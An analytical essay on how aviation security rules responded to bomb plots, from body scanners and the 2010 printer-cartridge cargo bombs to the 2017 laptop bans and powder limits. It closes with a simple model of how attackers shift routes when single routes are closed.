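The yearly cost is uncertain. TSA estimated it at $296 million in its 2013 proposal. The final figure was lower mainly because the agency now counted only the hours officers spent operating scanners. The Congressional Research Service, working from earlier TSA statements, had estimated about $455 million a year for roughly 700 machines. To justify that cost, the scanners would have to prevent the bombing of an A320 about every three years.

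TSA listed four plots as evidence that the threat was real: Reid's shoe bomb, Abdulmutallab's underwear bomb, AQAP's parcel bombs of October 2010 and a second underwear bomb in 2012. None of these bombs passed through a US checkpoint, so scanners at US airports could not have stopped them. The case for those scanners depends on attacks they may have deterred.

Scanners abroad are more relevant to the attacks on record. Abdulmutallab boarded planes with his bomb in Nigeria and the Netherlands, and both countries were using scanners by 2016. TSA's calculation did not include those machines.

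### "Terrorists will find other ways to hide devices"

In part J of the rule, "Evolving Threats to Security", TSA responded to commenters who doubted the whole approach. Some said intelligence work, not screening, had stopped the plots TSA listed. Others credited locked cockpit doors and passengers who fight back. Several pointed out that non-metallic weapons had been around for decades. A few argued that TSA could not keep responding to non-metallic explosives in this way, because terrorists would find other places to hide them.

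TSA agreed with much of this, accepting that intelligence, cockpit doors and passengers all help. But it concluded that its own equipment and procedures must also keep changing, and said it was testing new technology "to stay ahead of evolving threats". Elsewhere in the rule, it argued that a measure can be worth having even if it is not foolproof, and that several imperfect layers together are more likely to stop an attack than one alone.

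The point about layers is a good reply to anyone who thinks a scanner is useless unless it catches everything, but it does not answer the commenters' question about cost. If attackers can change hiding places for less than TSA pays for equipment, then agreeing that security must keep evolving means accepting that the spending has no obvious end.

TSA could have made a better argument by pointing to how much the scanner covers. Shoe removal addresses one hiding place, and the 3-1-1 rule addresses one kind of material. A scanner covers most of the body's surface and can reveal solids, liquids and powders, including in places that no plot has yet used. To avoid it, an attacker has to do more than move the bomb to another piece of clothing.

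Body scanners still leave an attacker some options. They cannot detect objects inside the body, and they do not examine bags or cargo. Outside experts also disagreed about how well they work. Independent researchers calculated that backscatter machines, which TSA has since removed, could miss some explosives used in earlier plots. In 2012 the Congressional Research Service knew of no similar public study of millimeter-wave machines. Many small airports had no scanners. The Congressional Research Service noted that some of the September 2001 hijackers began their trip at a small airport in Portland, Maine, and changed planes in Boston without going through security again.

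AQAP's next known attempt, ten months after Flight 253, used parcels instead of a passenger. This looks like displacement, but the group may have been trying several methods at once. The following attempt is harder to explain as displacement, because the group returned to an underwear bomb.

### The 2012 bomb and later scanners

In spring 2012 AQAP built an improved underwear bomb, also without metal and meant for an airliner. The man it chose to carry the bomb was an informant, who took it out of Yemen and handed it over, so no airport had a chance to detect it. In its account, TSA says only that a foreign intelligence service recovered the device in April.

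By then the United States had hundreds of scanners, and AQAP could have read about them in the news. The group may have believed that its new design would get past them, or it may have planned to send the bomber through an airport that had none. Either way, it had not given up on hiding bombs under clothing. The scanners may have made it spend longer on the design, which would have given informants more opportunities, but there is no public evidence that this happened.

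TSA was already planning better scanners. It had set four performance levels, based largely on the size of the objects a machine must find, and in 2014 its scanners met only the first. Testing of the upgrade to the second level began 17 months late. GAO found that TSA had based its timetable on the manufacturers' promises without consulting government scientists about what was technically possible. GAO recommended that TSA set a realistic schedule before buying the next generation, and TSA agreed.

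The scanners took on a further task in July 2025, when TSA stopped X-raying most passengers' shoes, which some scanners reportedly cannot check.

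## Cargo rules after the parcel plots of 2010 and 2024

On October 27, 2010, a woman dropped off two parcels at the FedEx and UPS offices in Sana'a, Yemen. Each contained a desktop printer with a bomb hidden in its toner cartridge. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula (AQAP) had sent them, ten months after its underwear bomb failed over Detroit. A parcel bomb needed no suicide bomber, and nobody had to carry it past a metal detector or body scanner.

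The addresses on the parcels were former locations of Chicago synagogues, and the recipients' names came from the history of the Crusades and the Spanish Inquisition. US and British officials believed the planes were the real targets.

Staff in Sana'a X-rayed both parcels and did not notice the bombs. Each parcel then left Yemen on a passenger plane. One went to Dubai and continued on UPS cargo planes to Cologne and then East Midlands Airport in England. The other flew to Dubai on two Qatar Airways passenger jets. Screeners in Dubai X-rayed it again and missed the bomb. A spokesman for the German federal police, who reviewed the Dubai images, said the images would not have shown the bomb.

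A tip from Saudi Arabia stopped the plot. On October 28 Prince Mohammed bin Nayef, whom an AQAP suicide bomber had tried to kill the year before, phoned John Brennan, a White House adviser. The Saudis supplied the tracking numbers and said to look for toner cartridges. Their information reportedly came from an AQAP member who had surrendered earlier that month, though Yemeni officials suspected the Saudis had another informant inside the group.

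The police at East Midlands had the tracking number but could not find the bomb, even after they X-rayed the printer, swabbed it for traces of explosive and brought in sniffer dogs. They kept the parcel but let the plane leave for Philadelphia, and later reopened the area they had sealed off. US officials insisted on another search. After hearing that officials in Dubai had found a bomb in the other printer, the British sent theirs to a government laboratory, which found the explosive that afternoon. The police had already disarmed the bomb without realizing it, about three hours before it was due to explode.

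A warning had also come in mid-September, when US intelligence intercepted three parcels that people linked to AQAP had sent from Yemen to Chicago. Officials searched them, found no explosives and did not confiscate them. The group may have been testing the route.

### What AQAP said the plot was for

In November 2010 AQAP described the plot, which it called "Operation Hemorrhage", in a special issue of *Inspire*, its English-language magazine. The group said the plot cost $4,200 in total and took three months to prepare. It said it wanted to burden Western economies by forcing governments to adopt expensive security measures for air freight. It did not mind if officials intercepted the parcels, because governments would still have to pay for those measures.

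AQAP also said that it had studied airport security equipment, including body scanners, after the failure over Detroit. This is better evidence of displacement than the ten-month gap between the plots, because it shows the group looking for a way around particular detectors. Investigators believed that Ibrahim al-Asiri had built the bombs for both plots.

The group's account of its motives is less reliable. It wrote that account after both bombs had failed, when it had good reason to present the result as a success. It had also claimed responsibility for the crash of a UPS cargo plane in September 2010, which investigators traced to an unrelated cause. AQAP said in the magazine that it had chosen cargo planes, which carry only a small crew, because it wanted economic damage more than deaths. But Yemen had no regular cargo flights, so the group probably knew that its bombs would first travel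 on passenger planes. Provoking an expensive response was probably one of several aims, and it became the most useful one to advertise after the bombs failed.

A $42 million rule could be worth the money if it prevented the loss of one airliner, even though it would cost 10,000 times as much as the $4,200 plot. AQAP's figure makes almost any response look extravagant, but it leaves out the group's risk of losing its bomb maker or exposing its members. AQAP's strategy works best against a government that answers every plot, even a foiled one, with an expensive search of everything.

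### The August 2010 deadline

Congress had already ordered something close to that for passenger planes in a 2007 law, which required TSA to establish a system for screening all their cargo by August 2010. In March 2010 Lord told Congress that TSA was setting up a program to share the screening among companies in the supply chain, but was having trouble attracting participants, finishing its assessments of the equipment and overseeing the additional companies.

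The deadline passed less than three months before the parcels left Sana'a, but the requirement did not cover them. They were due to enter the United States on cargo planes, for which the law is looser. According to U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Enhanced Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS)* (2025), TSA must have a system to "screen, inspect, or otherwise ensure the security" of that cargo, which allows checks short of examining every parcel. Passenger planes did carry the bombs, but on flights between Yemen, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where the US requirement did not apply.

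TSA also missed the deadline for cargo on passenger flights arriving from abroad, and later moved it to December 2012. But screening more cargo would have helped only if the screening could detect the bombs. Staff had X-rayed both parcels at least once, so a law requiring an X-ray would not have exposed the bombs.

### Toner limits and country bans

The first responses were narrow. The United States and Britain banned air cargo from Yemen and soon from Somalia too, although neither parcel had come from Somalia. On November 8 Janet Napolitano, the US Homeland Security secretary, banned toner and ink cartridges weighing more than 16 ounces from carry-on and checked bags on domestic and US-bound passenger flights. The ban also covered some cargo shipments from abroad. Britain banned cartridges over 500 grams from hand luggage, and from air cargo unless they came from a regular shipper with approved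 security.

The toner limit caused little inconvenience, since few people travel with a large printer cartridge, but it was unusually narrow for a rule adopted after a plot. Applying it to luggage was also odd, because the bombs had traveled as freight. An attacker could avoid the limit by hiding a bomb in some other household device.

A country ban covers every kind of object, so it is more useful in the first days after a plot, when officials do not know how many more bombs are on the way. It is also easier to justify for Yemen, which sent little air freight, than for a major exporter. But a group can evade the ban by sending its parcels from a neighboring country.

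### Checking the data before loading

The more general response was to examine the information about a shipment before it went onto a plane. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the agency that controls goods entering the country, had received this data electronically since a 2003 rule, but for most routes the deadline was four hours before landing. A plane on a long flight could be in the air for hours before CBP knew what it was carrying.

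In December 2010, about six weeks after the plot, CBP and TSA started a voluntary pilot called Air Cargo Advance Screening (ACAS). It works in three steps.

1. The airline, or another company such as a freight forwarder, sends CBP six items of data before loading: the sender's name and address, the recipient's name and address, a description of the goods, the number of pieces, the weight and the air waybill number, which identifies the shipment.
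2. CBP's computers compare these items with law enforcement and intelligence records and look for suspicious combinations. CBP and TSA staff assess the results together.
3. If the data are too vague, CBP asks for more. If the shipment looks risky, CBP requires enhanced screening by a company that TSA recognizes for the purpose. If the evidence points to a bomb, CBP issues a "do-not-load" instruction, and the shipment must stay off the plane.

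Companies already had to send all six items of data later in the journey, so ACAS mainly required them to send the data earlier. This made it a fairly economical response to AQAP's strategy, because it reserved the slow, expensive searches for a small share of parcels.

Making the program compulsory took much longer. CBP expanded the pilot in October 2012, but participation remained voluntary until the requirement took effect on June 12, 2018, more than seven and a half years after the plot. GAO's *Department of Homeland Security, U.S. Customs and Border Protection* gives the same effective date. Companies also had a period to adjust before full enforcement. That period was about to end when CBP issued its bulletin *Air Cargo Advanced Screening (ACAS) Informed Compliance Period Ending* (2019).

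The European Union built a similar check into its customs system, Import Control System 2. The check applies to goods flown into the EU from outside. From March 2021, postal services and express carriers had to send data before loading, and the rest of the air cargo industry had to do so from March 2023.

Such a check could plausibly have flagged the printers, since it makes little sense to ship an ordinary office printer from Yemen to Chicago. U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses them as an example of an abnormal relationship between sender and recipient that data could reveal. But flagging a parcel usually leads to a search, and the police at East Midlands searched the right parcel and found nothing. A do-not-load instruction avoids this problem, but CBP issues one only when it has signs of an immediate, lethal threat. The rule also sets the deadline at loading for the flight to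 the United States, and by then a parcel may already have flown on several other planes.

### Fires in Leipzig, Poland and Birmingham

On July 19, 2024, someone in Vilnius, Lithuania, sent four parcels with incendiary devices hidden among massage cushions and cosmetics. Two were going to Britain by air with DHL and two to Poland by truck with DPD. According to Daily Baltic's *Court begins reviewing recordings in DHL incendiary parcel case* (2026), three caught fire, and officers intercepted the fourth, which had malfunctioned. One of the three ignited at Leipzig Airport in Germany early on July 20, shortly before workers were due to load it onto a plane for Britain. Another burned in a truck in Poland, and the third in a DHL warehouse in Birmingham.

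Philippe Bauer, a DHL security director, told the Vilnius court in August 2026 that the plane at Leipzig should have left at 5:30 a.m. and that the device ignited at 5:43. "We were lucky that the plane was late," he said, according to BNS's *Nagrinėjant padegamųjų siuntų bylą apklaustas vienas DHL vadovų* (2026). The parcel was in a container with 140 shipments. Both DHL parcels had already flown to Germany, and the second went on to Britain without igniting in the air.

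Prosecutors put the damage at nearly €400,000 in Britain, €126,000 in Germany and almost €62,000 in Poland. A fire on board could have destroyed a plane. In October 2024, Polish prosecutors said the group was also testing the route for later parcels to the United States and Canada. This helps explain why fires in Europe led to new American rules.

Lithuanian investigators concluded that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, organized the attacks. Russia has denied involvement. In November 2025, CBP wrote more cautiously that the fires appeared intentional but that investigators were still examining who was responsible and why.

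Five men, citizens of Lithuania, Ukraine and Russia, are on trial in Vilnius on terrorism charges, and all have pleaded not guilty. One of them, Daniil Jencius, told the court that a man he met in Kaliningrad, a Russian territory bordering Lithuania, had paid him about €500 a trip to hide phone cards and a bag of goods in Kaunas. He said he had carried out the tasks but did not know he was working for a terrorist group. The court was still reviewing recordings in October 2026, according to Diena.lt's *DHL padegamųjų siuntų byla*.

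The wider investigation has identified at least 16 people. Organizers recruited many of them for single tasks and paid them in cryptocurrency, often choosing people in financial or social difficulty. People recruited this way are unlikely to be on a watchlist.

A German case shows that plotters can also use parcels for reconnaissance. In August 2026 a court in Stuttgart convicted a Ukrainian man over two packages containing GPS trackers, sent to Ukraine in March 2025, and acquitted two other defendants (Associated Press' *Ukrainian convicted of espionage in Germany gets prison* (2026)). The court found that the Russian organizers wanted to explore opportunities for sabotage, according to The Jerusalem Post's *German court convicts Ukrainian man over Russian parcel bomb plot*. The headline is misleading because the packages held trackers, not bombs. Like AQAP's trial parcels of September 2010,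 they would have passed any search for explosives.

### New questions about the sender

The United States responded faster to the 2024 fires than to the 2010 printer bombs. On August 30, 2024, CBP asked companies to send additional data voluntarily. On November 21, 2025, 16 months after the fires, it required much of that data. The rule took effect the same day, before the public had commented, and CBP justified the urgency partly with classified intelligence about a specific threat.

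For every shipment, companies must now give the recipient's email address and phone number, the place where the sender packed the goods or the carrier will collect them, and the person or business that will physically receive them. If the sender is not a "verified known consignor", a shipper whose security a recognized authority has approved, companies must also give further details, including the sender's contact details, how often the customer ships and how the customer paid.

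The rule requires the most information about customers with little or no shipping history. For many of them, companies must report the cost of shipping and an address identifying the device used to arrange it, which can't be masked by a virtual private network or similar tool. Customers who walk into a shipping outlet must show photo identification, and staff must check that it matches them. CBP estimates that high-volume customers account for about 80 percent of the shipments it reviews. The rule exempts these customers from some of the requirements, so much of the extra work falls on the remaining 20 percent of shipments.

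These questions stay relevant when an attacker switches from printers to massage cushions, unlike a toner limit. But an attacker who can pass for an established customer faces fewer of them, and PreCheck has the same weakness. An attacker might take over a business account, pay its owner to send a parcel, or use false papers. According to the Lithuanian indictment, the man who sent the Vilnius parcels used a false identity.

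### Should the post-2010 system have caught the Vilnius parcels?

Most of the measures introduced after 2010 did not apply to the two parcels that went by air.

| Measure | What it covers | Did it apply to the DHL parcels? |
|---|---|---|
| Toner limits | Large printer cartridges | No, they contained none |
| Country bans | Cargo from Yemen and Somalia | No, they came from Lithuania |
| US advance data | Cargo on flights to the United States | No, they were going to Britain |
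| EU advance data | Goods flown into the EU from outside | No, they started inside the EU |
| X-ray screening | The contents of the parcel | Yes, but it missed the devices |

The 2024 plot therefore does not show that the data checks failed, because governments had not applied them to these flights. European officials had treated a parcel from another member state as less of a risk than one from outside the EU. That was reasonable for most parcels, but not for those sent by a group that could recruit people inside the EU.

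X-ray screening failed in 2024. BNS reports that Bauer acknowledged the security measures of the time were insufficient and said the rules had since become stricter. DHL had more reason to expect this failure than the screeners of 2010 did, because the printer bombs had already shown that an X-ray could miss a device inside an ordinary household product.

Extending the data check to flights within Europe would close the geographic gap, but it might not have stopped these parcels. A box of massage cushions and cosmetics sent from Lithuania to England looks much more ordinary than a printer sent from Yemen to a synagogue in Chicago, and the six original data items would probably have raised no alarm. The newer questions about the sender's identity and shipping history would have given officials more information, but they would also have flagged many honest people sending a single parcel.

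## Laptop and powder rules of 2017 and 2018

The printer bombs of 2010 showed that an X-ray could miss explosives inside an ordinary electronic device. By the summer of 2014, US intelligence officials worried that al-Qaeda was working on a bomb that would pass through airport security unnoticed. On July 2 Jeh Johnson, then the Homeland Security secretary, ordered TSA to tighten screening at certain foreign airports with direct flights to the United States. As one of the new measures, TSA announced the following Sunday that passengers at some of these airports would have to switch on their phones and other devices before boarding, and that a device that did not start could not go on the plane. AP reported that there was no indication of a specific threat or that anyone had built such a bomb.

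TSA kept the list of airports secret, and Britain issued a similar warning, according to *Joint U.S./UK Warning on International Travel* (2014), a client alert from the law firm Faegre Drinker. The power-on check takes a few seconds and needs no equipment. It relies on the assumption that a device emptied to make room for explosives will no longer work, so it may catch a crude bomb but cannot show that a device that turns on is safe.

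In September 2025, TSA still warned on its website that officers might ask travelers to power up a device and that it would not allow "powerless devices" on board.

### Flight 159

On February 2, 2016, a bomb exploded aboard Daallo Airlines Flight 159 as it climbed out of Mogadishu, Somalia, bound for Djibouti with 74 passengers and seven crew. *Accident to the AIRBUS*, the official report by Somalia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Branch, puts the explosion at 10,400 feet, about six minutes after takeoff, though news reports at the time said 15 or 20 minutes. The blast tore a hole of about one square meter in the fuselage, threw one passenger out of the plane and seriously injured three others. The pilots landed safely 12 minutes later. Investigators concluded that the dead passenger had set off a device in a laptop.

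The Somali Islamist group al-Shabaab claimed the attack. According to DW, Daallo's chief executive said the bomber had meant to take a Turkish Airlines flight that did not fly that day because of bad weather.

Accounts of how the laptop got aboard seem to conflict. A source close to the investigation said it had passed through the airport's X-ray machines (CNN's *'Sophisticated' laptop bomb on Somali plane got through X-ray machine*). But DW's *Somali plane bomb possibly hidden in laptop* (2016) reported that Somali intelligence officials had released footage that appeared to show someone handing the suspect a laptop after he had cleared security. Both could be true if an accomplice had taken the laptop through the X-ray first. In May 2016 a military court gave two men life sentences, one of them in his absence. The court found the other, a former senior security officer at the airport, guilty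 of making the bomb (Fox News, 2016).

In a trade magazine editorial, *Daallo Airlines Flight D3 159*, Baum (2016) treated the bombing as a warning about insiders. That reading suggests a different remedy, because a better detector or a laptop ban might stop a passenger from carrying a bomb through the checkpoint but wouldn't help much if an airport worker can hand it over on the other side.

### Two bans on the same day

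Thirteen months later, on March 21, 2017, the United States banned large electronics from the cabin on direct flights from ten airports: Amman, Cairo, Istanbul Atatürk, Jeddah, Riyadh, Kuwait, Casablanca, Doha, Dubai and Abu Dhabi. According to DHS's *Aviation Security Enhancements for Select Last Point of Departure Airports* (2017), passengers had to check any electronics larger than a smartphone, including cameras and e-readers. Airlines had 96 hours to comply. The ban also applied to members of trusted-traveler programs and to US officials with government laptops.

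Britain announced its own ban later the same day. The UK government's *Additional hand luggage restrictions on some flights to the UK* gives exact dimensions, whereas the Americans had told travelers to ask their airline if they were unsure what counted as a smartphone. IBTimes UK's *Airline laptop, phone and tablet ban* lists 14 airlines under the British ban, including British Airways and easyJet, and notes that the American ban affected only foreign airlines.

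| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Flights from | Ten airports in Turkey, Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Morocco, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates | Turkey, Egypt, Jordan, Saudi Arabia, Lebanon and Tunisia |
| Airlines | Nine, all foreign | 14, six of them British |
| Devices | Almost anything larger than a smartphone | Phones, laptops and tablets over 16 × 9.3 × 1.5 cm, and some accessories |
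| End of the ban | July 2 to 19, 2017 | In stages from July 2017 to January 2019 |

Only four countries were on both lists. Britain left out Dubai, Abu Dhabi and Doha, three of the main hubs for long-distance passengers. It is hard to see why a laptop too dangerous for the cabin of a flight from Dubai to New York was acceptable on a flight from Dubai to London. The two governments may have had different intelligence, or read the same intelligence differently. Britain refused to discuss the matter, and DHS said only that it had chosen the airports "based on the current threat picture".

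In a question-and-answer page issued with the ban, DHS said that terrorist groups were trying to smuggle explosives in "various consumer items". It pointed to Flight 159 and to the Metrojet bombing of 2015, in which the bomb was in a soda can, and said terrorist propaganda had promoted both attacks. It did not describe a specific plot. The department confirmed only when the ban ended that it had acted on threats that terrorists were developing ways to hide explosives in laptops and other electronics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. ends airline laptop ban* (2017).

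Neither ban would have applied to Flight 159, which flew between two African cities. As a response to that bombing, the bans protected other routes against the same kind of attack.

### Laptops in the hold

DHS did not explain why a laptop was safer in the hold. One likely reason is that many airports already used CT scanners on checked bags. Another is that a passenger cannot reach the hold to set off a bomb by hand. But AQAP had designed its printer bombs to explode with nobody near them, so moving laptops to the hold did little to stop that kind of attack.

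TSA also planned to screen more checked bags at 14 US airports after some international flights landed. This could protect passengers' connecting flights, but not the transatlantic flights they had just taken.

The main safety objection was the risk of fire. On the day of the announcement, the Flight Safety Foundation pointed out in *U.S. Restricts Electronic Device Carry-Ons from 10 International Airports* (2017) that the ban would put more devices with lithium batteries in checked bags. A damaged or faulty lithium battery can overheat and burn. In the cabin, someone will probably notice the smoke and the crew can deal with it, but nobody can reach a suitcase in the hold during a flight.

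Safety regulations already barred spare batteries from the hold for this reason, and the British ban barred them from the cabin too. A week after announcing the ban, the British government had to clarify that passengers on the affected routes could not bring spare batteries or portable chargers at all.

Neither government weighed the added risk of fire against the reduced risk of a bomb in its announcement. With ten airports covered, fairly few extra laptops went in the hold. There would have been far more if the ban had spread to Europe, as airlines expected that spring.

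### The end of the US ban

DHS was vague about how long the ban would last. Its page said "until the threat changes" in one answer and indefinitely in another. It answered the question of why the ban would not go on forever like the liquids limit with only "See above." Emirates had told passengers to expect the ban to last until October, according to AirlineRatings' *UK joins ban on carry-on electronic devices from the Middle East*.

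By then American and European officials had been discussing tighter security for months. Fortune (2017) reported that airlines feared the laptop ban would be extended to Europe because business travelers, who use laptops in flight, pay at least double the average fare. A European industry official said the Americans had suggested swabbing for traces of explosive, stricter vetting of airport staff and more detection dogs instead.

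On June 28, 2017, John Kelly, then the Homeland Security secretary, announced new security requirements for every commercial flight to the United States. DHS's *Aviation Enhanced Security Measures for All Commercial Flights to the United States* (2017) gives the daily total as about 2,100 flights and 325,000 passengers, from some 280 airports in 105 countries. Airlines had to screen passengers and their electronics more closely and improve security around parked aircraft and in passenger areas. DHS also called for more dogs, newer equipment and more airports where travelers go through US border checks before departure. It published few details and warned airlines that they could face further restrictions if they did not comply.

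"We cannot play international whack-a-mole with each new threat," Kelly said, according to DW's *US tells airlines to boost screening* (2017). Officials briefing reporters admitted that the department had spent years catching up with underwear bombs, liquids and now laptops (The Washington Times, 2017). They said the ten airports could get off the list by adopting the stricter screening. Airlines would have preferred measures based on the risk at each airport, but the department wanted one international standard.

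A standard for the whole airport could replace the ban because the ban was a substitute for inspection. Screeners who can test each laptop do not need to keep all of them out of the cabin. The standard also addressed a risk the ban had ignored, that an insider could pass a bomb to a passenger, as apparently happened in Mogadishu. Vetting staff and guarding aircraft make this harder.

The tests may not be reliable, since swabs and dogs both missed the printer bomb at East Midlands in 2010. Kelly acknowledged a blind spot in X-ray screening at a conference in July 2017 and expected airports to move to CT scanners over several years, according to the Aspen Institute's *Top Homeland Security Officials Talk Terrorism at Aspen Security Forum*. DHS therefore let laptops back into the cabin before most checkpoints had the CT scanners it considered the real solution.

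The airports came off the list quickly. Abu Dhabi was first, on July 2, four days after Kelly's speech. Its main airline, Etihad, credited the airport's facility where passengers clear US immigration before they fly (Fortune's *U.S. Lifts Laptop Ban on Inbound Flights From Abu Dhabi* (2017)). Dubai and Istanbul followed by July 5. Doha, Amman and Kuwait were next, then Cairo on July 12 and Casablanca on July 13, according to SmarterTravel. Jeddah followed on July 17. Riyadh was last, on July 19, after a US team had inspected both Saudi airports (DW's *US laptop ban completely lifted* (2017)).

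Four days is too short to buy and install much equipment. Abu Dhabi probably either met the standard with equipment it already had or had begun preparing during the talks.

By October 2018, TSA was on the tenth version of the directive behind the new standard, according to GAO, and US airlines said some of the changes came from their feedback. The directive still required closer screening of electronics larger than a phone. Kelly had replaced a laptop ban at ten airports with extra scrutiny of laptops at 280.

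### The Sydney plot

Ten days after the US ban ended, Australian police arrested two brothers in Sydney, Khaled and Mahmoud Khayat, who had tried to bomb an Etihad flight to Abu Dhabi. Islamic State operatives in Syria had directed them since January. In April the group sent them a partly built bomb by air cargo from Turkey. It was hidden in a welding machine, and nobody detected it on the way.

On July 15 the brothers took the finished bomb to Sydney Airport, hidden in a meat grinder in the hand luggage of a third brother, Amer, who did not know about it. An airline employee at check-in told Amer that his bags were over the 7 kg limit. Khaled grew nervous and took the grinder out, and Amer flew without it. Police learned of the plot only on July 26, from a foreign intelligence service.

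The bomb never reached the checkpoint. Australian police later took a replica through screening at several airports, and screeners detected it every time. The plot therefore exposed a weakness in cargo screening more than in passenger screening. TSA responded first with a cargo rule. In September 2017, it required airlines carrying cargo from Turkey to the United States to send DHS data about the shipments in advance, nine months before such data became compulsory for air cargo in general.

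The plotters probably did not choose the meat grinder in response to the laptop ban. The plot began two months before the ban, and no American or British restriction applied to a flight from Sydney to Abu Dhabi.

### Powders

The other response was a rule on powders, which took effect on June 30, 2018. Passengers flying to the United States from abroad faced extra screening if they carried more than 350 ml of powder, about a soda can's worth, in their hand luggage. A TSA official said the Sydney plot had "contributed to the current focus on powders", and that the rule had taken nearly a year because the agency wanted to assess the threat and test what was needed (Afar's *TSA Implements New Carry-On Rules for Powders*).

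"Contributed" is a suitably weak word because TSA had begun spot checks on powders long before. In a blog post, TSA (2009) told passengers that officers would test some powders with X-ray machines and mobile kits, and that passengers could bring any amount of powder unless it was a prohibited kind such as black powder. The 350 ml threshold was not new in 2018 either. TSA had applied it to domestic flights since the summer of 2017, according to Clarke (2018) in *TSA Extends Limit on Carry-On Powder to International Flights*.

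Reports differed on whether the rule was compulsory abroad. Clarke wrote that TSA was "requesting" that foreign airports follow it, while Keller (2018), in *What are the new TSA powder rules for flights?*, wrote that US officials would require the screening. Keller's version fits better with the airlines' notices, such as Delta's *TSA Powder Restrictions*, which calls the measures requirements.

TSA encourages passengers to put large amounts of powder in checked bags, both at US checkpoints and on flights from abroad, but does not require it. Screening is mandatory in both cases. At US checkpoints, passengers must put containers over the threshold in a separate bin for the X-ray, and officers may open them, according to TSA's *Protein or Energy Powders*. On flights from abroad, TSA says, screeners keep any powder they cannot clear out of the cabin and throw it away.

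This makes the powder rule much milder than the liquids limit. Officers inspect a tub of protein powder over the threshold more closely, and if it passes, the passenger can keep it.

The powder rule was still in force in June 2026, when Afar's travel guide *TSA's 3-1-1 Rule* listed the separate bin as a current requirement. The US cabin ban on laptops has not returned.

### Why the laptop ban was so short

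The American ban lasted less than four months, compared with almost 19 years for compulsory shoe removal and more than 20 for the limit on liquids. It covered ten of more than 250 airports with direct flights to the United States, so TSA could inspect and clear them one at a time, whereas the shoe and liquid rules applied at every checkpoint in the country.

The cost also fell on companies that could complain effectively, whereas taking off shoes slightly annoys millions of people without sending them to a rival airline. Gulf airlines blamed American travel restrictions, including the laptop ban, for weaker demand (Cornwell, 2017, *U.S. ends controversial laptop ban on Middle East carriers*). The threat of extending the ban to Europe worried a much larger part of the industry.

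Finally, existing measures could replace the laptop ban. An airport could start using swabs, dogs and closer searches within days. The liquids limit had no such substitute until CT scanners reached the checkpoint.

The British ban suggests that a short list of airports was not enough by itself to end a ban quickly. It also covered only a few countries, and it directly affected British airlines. Yet the UK government's *Changes to UK aviation security* (2017), a page that officials updated as they cleared each airport, did not list Jeddah, Riyadh and Beirut as free of restrictions until January 2019. American inspectors had been satisfied with the two Saudi airports almost 18 months earlier. Britain may have asked for more, or the airports may have had less reason to hurry. Either way, the threat from a laptop in Riyadh cannot have depended much on whether the plane was going to London or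 New York.

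## What a narrow rule gains against attackers who adapt

In November 2009, six weeks before the underwear bomb over Detroit, the security researcher Bruce Schneier argued in *Beyond Security Theater* that reactive rules are mostly futile. If airports screen shoes and confiscate liquids, and the next terrorists hide solid explosives in other clothing, he wrote, "we've wasted our money". He saw no sense in paying for measures that merely force terrorists to make a minor change of tactics or target.

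His argument depends on how minor the change is. The rule has achieved little if the attacker's next choice is almost as good as the one it took away, but it may have been well worth having if the next choice is much worse.

### A model with three routes

Suppose an attacker knows three ways to get a bomb onto an airliner. Route A has a 0.5 chance of success, route B 0.4 and route C 0.1. He could also attack a target outside aviation, such as a train station. If destroying an airliner is worth 1 to him, attacking the station is worth 0.2, after accounting for his chance of success and the smaller effect. He always picks the option with the highest expected value. These numbers are illustrative.

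| Measures in force | A | B | C | New route D | Train station | Attacker's best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 0.5 (A) |
| A closed | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 0.4 (B) |
| A and B closed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | 0.2 (station) |
| A and B closed, D invented | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.45 (D) |
| General measure | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | – | 0.2 | 0.25 (A) |
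| General measure, D invented | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.2 | 0.25 (A) |

Closing route A gains the government only 0.1, even though that route worked half the time, because the attacker moves to B. If the government closes B as well, he gives up on aviation, because C is a worse option for him than the train station. He then threatens people at the station instead of airline passengers, and the total gain is 0.3.

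The station may also be in another country. In their research review, *What We Have Learned about Terrorism since 9/11*, Gaibulloev and Sandler (2019) note that stronger defenses in the United States and other industrial countries may divert attacks to less secure ones. In their view, governments often rely too much on defenses that deflect attacks and too little on weakening terrorist groups, which protects every country a group might target.

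Closing routes A and B together gains more than the sum of closing each alone. Closing B alone gains nothing, because the attacker is using A. Closing A alone gains 0.1, and closing both gains 0.3. Schneier's argument is therefore strongest when a government has closed one good route and left another open, and weakest when it is about to close the last good one.

In the model, perfecting a single rule can also be a waste. A check that stops one in five attempts on route A lowers the chance of success there to 0.4, the same as on B. A check that stops every attempt gains no more, because the attacker can use B instead. Suppose the government has the budget to take a total of 0.3 off the chances of success. If it spends everything on A, the attacker's best chance falls by 0.1, to 0.4. If it takes 0.2 off A and 0.1 off B, the best chance falls by 0.2, to 0.3.

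A general measure works against every route onto a plane. If it halves the attacker's chance of success on all three routes, the best remaining chance is 0.25, an immediate gain of 0.25 for the defender. That is better than closing A alone but slightly worse than closing both A and B. The general measure's main advantage comes when the attacker invents route D, which has a 0.45 chance of success. Closing A and B does nothing against D, so the combined gain from those closures shrinks from 0.3 to 0.05. But if the general measure also halves D's chance, to 0.225, the attacker has no reason to use D, because an existing route still offers 0.25.

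This comparison does not include price. A government can look up what a body scanner costs, but nobody can say how much more intelligence work it would take to halve every attacker's chances.

In *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, the political scientist Powell (2007) formally analyzed how a defender should divide a limited budget when a terrorist group will respond to the defender's choices. In his baseline case, money spent on one site does nothing to protect the others, much as closing one route leaves the others open. He then added the option of spending on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed.

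Powell also considered a defender who is unsure which targets the terrorists prefer. This uncertainty matters in the example because, if the train station were really worth 0.45 to the attacker, closing A would gain only 0.05 and closing B would add nothing.

### When the patching ends

If the list of routes never grows, patching eventually ends. The government has to close only the routes that the attacker prefers to the best target outside aviation, which in the example means two routes. It can leave route C open because the attacker would rather attack the train station.

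The contest starts again if the attacker invents a new route. Suppose developing it costs him *c*, measured on the same scale, and it succeeds with a chance of *q*. His outside option is worth *v*, and he can use the new route *m* times before the government closes it. Inventing it is worthwhile only if

m × (q − v) > c

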